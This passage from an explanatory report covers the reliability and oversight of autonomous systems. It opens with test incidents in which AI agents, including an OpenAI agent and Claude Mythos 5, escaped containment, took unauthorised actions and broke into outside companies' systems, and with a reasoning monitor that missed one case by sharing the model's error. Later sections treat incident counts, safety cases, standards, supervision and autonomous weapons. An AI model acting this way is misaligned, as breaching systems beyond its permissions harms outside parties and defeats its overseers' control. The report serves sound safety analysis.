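Irregular also worked on Anthropic's tests, according to the AI Incident Database. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google may therefore share a cause, and they are poor evidence of how often security tests in general are faulty. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and initially found no agents hacking outsiders. The incidents are better evidence of how models behave, since models from three developers took the same kind of opportunity. But nobody has reported how many other models had that opportunity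 and didn't take it.

A faulty set-up can't explain every case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by itself, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI later found four more services that its agents had breached, according to Fortune (2026). In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

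McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that the incidents were failures of containment that long-established security practice would have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but adds that a model should behave well even when other protections fail. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised that the developers took so long to notice and were not watching the tests live.

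Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the possibility that such disclosures are partly marketing, because they advertise how capable the models are. This explanation fits Anthropic's July account better than its September one. The September account is less flattering to the models, and in it Anthropic admits that testing before release had revealed no sign of such serious misbehaviour.

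Anthropic has since checked which safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably block this type of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion, that the systems were simulated. Project Vend's manager similarly shared the mistake of the agent it supervised.

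In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore doesn't show how often they would act the same way on real systems.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where the model's safeguards are on and nobody is telling it to carry out an attack. That is plausible for Anthropic's own models. However, the AI Incident Database also lists a report that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-statistics portal during a research task, so such behaviour may not be limited to security tests.

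### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database logged 346 incidents in 2025, 179 of them involving deepfakes, according to an analysis reported by TechRound. It added another 148 between May and July 2026. In a summary of these, Atherton listed 11 under agents and cybersecurity and 18 under robots, vehicles and other physical systems. The OECD runs a larger monitor based on news stories, which had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. It includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, as well as incidents.

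These totals depend on what the compilers treat as one event. The AI Incident Database assigned three incident numbers to what Anthropic disclosed in July, one for each organisation affected, but only one to Google's incident, which also affected three companies. Meta's incident appears to be listed twice in the OECD monitor. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the event as harm to property.

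Incident counts also depend on where people look. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched for older cases there and found a cluster, which is weak evidence of how common such cases are in Kosovo compared with other countries. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years also keep changing. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August.

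Even a perfectly consistent database would not provide a failure rate, because

recorded incidents = number of tasks × chance of failure per task × chance that someone records the failure

Incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. If people gave AI systems twice as many tasks each year and the chance of recording a failure stayed the same, the failure rate would have fallen by a quarter each year. If use grew by 20% a year instead, the failure rate would have risen by a quarter each year. The database alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that share also depends on how much other AI news there is.

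The chance that someone records a failure matters just as much. Suppose a database lists five cases in which agents deleted important files, and people gave agents 100 million tasks in which they could have done so. The deletion rate would be one in 20 million if every case reached the database, but one in 20,000 if only one in 1,000 did.

A developer can get a better estimate by searching its own records, but it still has to choose the right denominator. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found six in which the model attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. After it widened the search to 481 million records, the total rose to seven, or about one in 69 million. Most of those records came from tasks that gave a model little reason or opportunity to attack anything, so the lower rate does not mean that the models are safer.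 In the simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5's rate was about 80%. That figure would be the most relevant of the three for someone about to repeat the faulty test with the same model, despite doubts about how well the simulation matches reality.

For a coding agent, the equivalent of Waymo's mileage and crash counts would be the number of tasks in which it could have deleted live data and the number in which it did so without permission.

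### Error types in cars, weapons, aircraft and agents

The same broad types of error occur in very different machines. Misreading a goal is the clearest exception. Designers fixed the goals of Patriot and MCAS in advance, whereas Operator had to work out what Fowler wanted from an ordinary sentence. An agent can also be wrong about its situation in more ways than a car can, since it may have to judge whether its surroundings are real and what it is allowed to do.

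In the table, a dash means that none of these well-documented cases clearly fits, not that the error can't happen.

| Type of error | Cars | Weapons | Aircraft | Software agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misperception | Uber's software kept changing its label for a pedestrian | Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles | A faulty sensor gave MCAS a false angle | Models misread pictures in tests of easy questions |
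| Wrong belief about context | A Cruise taxi pulled over as if after a minor side impact | Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but most aircraft were friendly | — | Claude Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated |
| Goal misread | Waymo's software sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of closed lanes | — | — | Operator bought eggs when asked to find the cheapest |
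| Interaction between systems | A power cut led many Waymo cars to ask for remote help at once | Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars | One false reading set off MCAS and several other warnings together | Project Vend's manager approved most of the shopkeeper's lenient requests |
| Failed handover to a person | Uber's car did not alert its distracted operator when it delayed braking | Patriot crews trusted the software's label | The Lion Air pilots' manual did not mention MCAS | Operator did not ask for approval before paying |

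## Standards, operating limits and supervision

Developers and regulators have to decide whether to release an autonomous system without knowing its failure rate in every situation. In *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, Smith (2022) explains that regulators of dangerous industries would ideally demand near-certainty, but complex software has made this unachievable. Instead, they set a threshold of acceptable risk that developers have to show their systems meet.

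Smith gives the example of the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's blood. From 2005 to 2009, the United States recorded 56,000 incidents involving these pumps, including injuries and deaths. The Food and Drug Administration responded partly by suggesting that manufacturers validate their software and write explicit safety cases.

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists mainly of claims about the system, evidence that supports them, and arguments explaining why the evidence is enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components, in work for Britain's defence research laboratory. They point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test. The developer has to divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one, and then justify the division,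 since the narrower claims may leave something out.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim lacks support. For example, a robot driving into a pedestrian rebuts the claim that it always detects pedestrians. Finding that every pedestrian in the tests wore a bright jacket undercuts the claim, which could still be true, because the tests are then much weaker evidence for it.

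To find defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim), Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim. Quantifying the remaining doubt is still a research problem, so assessors often just judge whether it is small enough.

### A safety case for a delivery robot

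Suppose a company wants a robot to carry parcels along a university's footpaths at walking speed, in dry daylight. The company claims that the robot will hit a person in its path less than once in 100,000 encounters. By the 3/*p* rule, testing this directly would take 300,000 encounters without a hit.

The company instead bases its argument on tests of the robot's parts. A learned detector looks for people in camera images, and a separate laser sensor stops the robot when anything is close. Each passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. The company can therefore be at least 90% confident that both rates are below that limit. If the detector and sensor fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one in a million encounters, a limit ten times lower than the company claims.

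The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently, because low sun might blind both. If the laser fails in 5% of the encounters when the detector fails, the robot could hit someone once in 20,000 encounters, five times more often than claimed. To support its claim, the company has to show that the laser fails in less than 1% of those encounters, which takes about 300 detector failures that the laser handles correctly. Since the detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 failures would take 300,000 encounters, as many as the direct test. The company can save time only by causing detector failures deliberately, for example by testing in low sun, and arguing that they resemble natural ones.

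The rest of the case might include these claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company knows the main hazards | Six months of logs from a robot driven by remote control | The logs don't include a graduation day | Keep the robot indoors during large events |
| The detector recognises people | 3,000 staged encounters | All the volunteers were standing adults | Test with wheelchair users and child-sized dummies |
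| The robot works only in dry weather | Forecasts and a rain sensor | Rain starts during a delivery | Test whether the robot can park safely in rain |
| Updates don't make the robot less safe | Every new version passes the same tests | Engineers have tuned the software to those tests | Keep some tests secret from the engineers |

A long, well-organised safety case can still miss the most important hazard. The people who write it usually want to release the system, so an independent reviewer may be better at finding reasons to doubt its argument (defeaters).

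Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and gives evidence. They think failures should include getting the right result in an unacceptable way. For example, it would count as a failure if an agent issued the correct refund after reading another customer's private file.

### What the main standards require

Standards differ in whether they regulate how engineers build a system, what the developer has to argue or who has to approve it.

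| Standard | What it covers | Main requirement | Edition and legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Engineers test software against written requirements, more strictly where a failure would be worse | 2011; aviation regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules |
| ISO 21448 | Driving functions that can cause harm without any fault | Developers look for hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk | 2022; voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it |
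| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles and similar products | The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it | Third edition, 2023; voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons of the US Defense Department | Realistic testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" | 2023; department policy, not a law |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | AI in uses the law classes as high-risk | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | 2024; law, with a later start date for these duties |

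The aviation software standard DO-178C suits software whose rules people wrote. For software whose failure could cause a crash, it requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might push the nose down only if the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but testing four well-chosen ones is enough. Such tests can show that the program follows its rule, but not that the rule is safe. MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes, followed its specification.

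Testing that checks whether every part of the code has run reveals much less about a neural network than about conventional software. A network often runs the same code for every image, so a single photograph may exercise all of it. What the network has learned is stored in its parameters, which come from training rather than from written requirements.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing is broken, as when Uber's self-driving software kept relabelling a pedestrian. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the main difficulty is deciding when to stop searching.

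UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must consider, but leaves the design and the acceptable level of risk largely to the developer. Bloomfield and colleagues see it as part of a trend towards setting goals for new technologies without prescribing how to meet them. This flexibility is useful when methods change quickly, but two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

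The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions and to make the systems resilient to errors and faults, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but probably not issuing refunds. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety rules, and the Act excludes purely military systems. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

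### What operating limits gain and cost

An operating limit lowers a system's failure rate only if the situations it rules out are riskier than average. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 deliveries a week and fails in ten of them. Fifty of the deliveries, including six of the failures, take place in rain. If the company stops deliveries in rain, the robot makes 5% fewer deliveries and has 60% fewer failures, so its failure rate falls from 1% to 0.42% (four failures in 950 deliveries).

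If it then closes half the campus to the robot, and that half is no riskier than the rest, the robot makes 475 deliveries with two failures. The failure rate is still 0.42%, so there are fewer failures only because the robot makes fewer deliveries.

Somebody may still have to do the work that an operating limit excludes, and that carries its own risks. When Waymo withdrew from freeways, some of its passengers presumably travelled by human-driven car instead. A full comparison would include those trips.

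Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A robot can use a map and a clock to stay within a set area and set hours, but to obey a limit on weather, it must detect when the weather changes and respond safely. No one can enforce a rule that a robot may operate only in familiar situations, because the robot would have to recognise every unfamiliar one.

For software agents, the equivalent limits are permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. They want separate software to enforce these restrictions so that the agent can't override them. This would have protected Replit's user better than a code freeze written in ordinary language. The restrictions again make the system less useful, since read-only access to a database prevents an agent from repairing it as well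 as deleting it.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A developer can also start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

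The patient numbers provide only modest evidence. By the 3/*p* rule, 100 patients without a serious mistake support a rate below 3%, and 500 support a rate below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.5%, the system would probably make about 50 serious mistakes in its next 10,000 prescriptions. A weekly sample might also be slow to reveal a problem. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contain a mistake, the chance of seeing one in a given week is about 18%.

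The short drug list does more to limit the worst outcomes. The system can't prescribe isotretinoin capsules, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects, however badly it misjudges a patient. But patients who need stronger treatment still have to see a doctor. If Utah later allowed more drugs, results from the first 500 patients would provide little evidence of how safely the system prescribes the added drugs.

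### What human supervision requires

According to the ICRC, a person supervising an autonomous system needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene and have a way of doing so, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls. Supervision fails if any one of these is missing. Uber's operator was not watching the road, Cruise's remote staff had no time to act, and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots couldn't move the aircraft's tail by hand.

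The time a remote supervisor has to intervene depends on the vehicle's speed. Suppose the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a hazard and send a stop command. In that time, a delivery robot at 5 km/h travels about 3 metres, and a car at 64 km/h (40 mph) travels about 36 metres. A speed limit therefore makes supervision more effective, as well as making collisions less severe.

Supervisors have to predict what a system is about to do to judge when they will need to intervene. A less predictable system is therefore harder to supervise, though companies sometimes offer supervision as a solution to unpredictability.

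Even when all three conditions hold, people may trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to report an event, only 59% of its users responded correctly, compared with 97% of those working without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

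A follow-up study, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), found that two people working together made these mistakes as often as one person alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed bad advice, but not how many events they missed.

Incorrect automated suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 45%. The researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong, so a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to notice.

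Automation bias also weakens the evidence from a staged release. If Utah's physicians notice only half of the system's mistakes, 500 reviews without a recorded mistake are evidence of an error rate below 1.2%, rather than below 0.6%. A developer can measure what share of mistakes reviewers miss by planting some, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans.

A supervisor can also increase a good system's error rate. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases, and its supervisor corrects 60% of those mistakes but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions. The error rate rises to about 1.4%. Supervision may still be worthwhile if a wrong override merely causes a delay while an uncorrected mistake could kill someone. But as a system improves, its supervisor has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions it could wrongly override.

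### Whether autonomous weapons need binding limits

Militaries already limit and supervise most autonomous weapons. A 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 49 weapon systems that can select and attack targets by themselves. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining limits on the weapon, such as what it can target and how long it can operate, with human supervision and control of its surroundings, such as keeping civilians away.

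The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that operating limits on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. The user can't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, so the commander has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

Suppose a weapon would mistake certain civilian trucks for military ones, and these trucks appear at a rate of one per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. If the weapon searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, it has about a one-in-6,000 chance of meeting such a truck. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it will meet one on average.

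Some targets are also harder to judge in advance than others. A warship is always a military target, but a building may be one only because of how soldiers are using it at the time, and a soldier may surrender moments before a strike. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restricts the rest. It warns that militaries are loosening their existing limits, and points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before they came into wide use.

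Opponents of a new treaty point out that the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. The ICRC agrees that those laws apply to autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 also requires the US Defense Department to test such weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt its operator for further instructions. Senior officials review most new types before development and again before use.

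Opponents of a treaty can also argue that it would be hard to define and enforce. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions. The ICRC itself observed in 2019 that a software upgrade could make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous, and inspectors might not notice the change.

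Testing can show how a weapon responds to a given situation, but not which situations it will meet in a war. Limits on where and how long it operates narrow the range of situations, and both the directive and the ICRC's proposal include such limits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a military should be free to set and relax its own limits. The directive allows the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

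The Patriot shootings are evidence against relying on internal procedures, because exercises had revealed the identification problem and nobody fixed it. But the proposed treaty might not have prevented the shootings either. Patriot was a supervised weapon for use against missiles and aircraft, and it killed military aircrew, whereas the treaty's limits on where weapons may operate are meant to protect civilians.

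The review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reached a compromise on the dispute without a vote in Geneva on November 21, 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, but according to JURIST the count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

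The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Løvold, who works for a group that supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a draft at about 2:00 a.m. on the last night still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted the second phrase.

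The final agreement gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.
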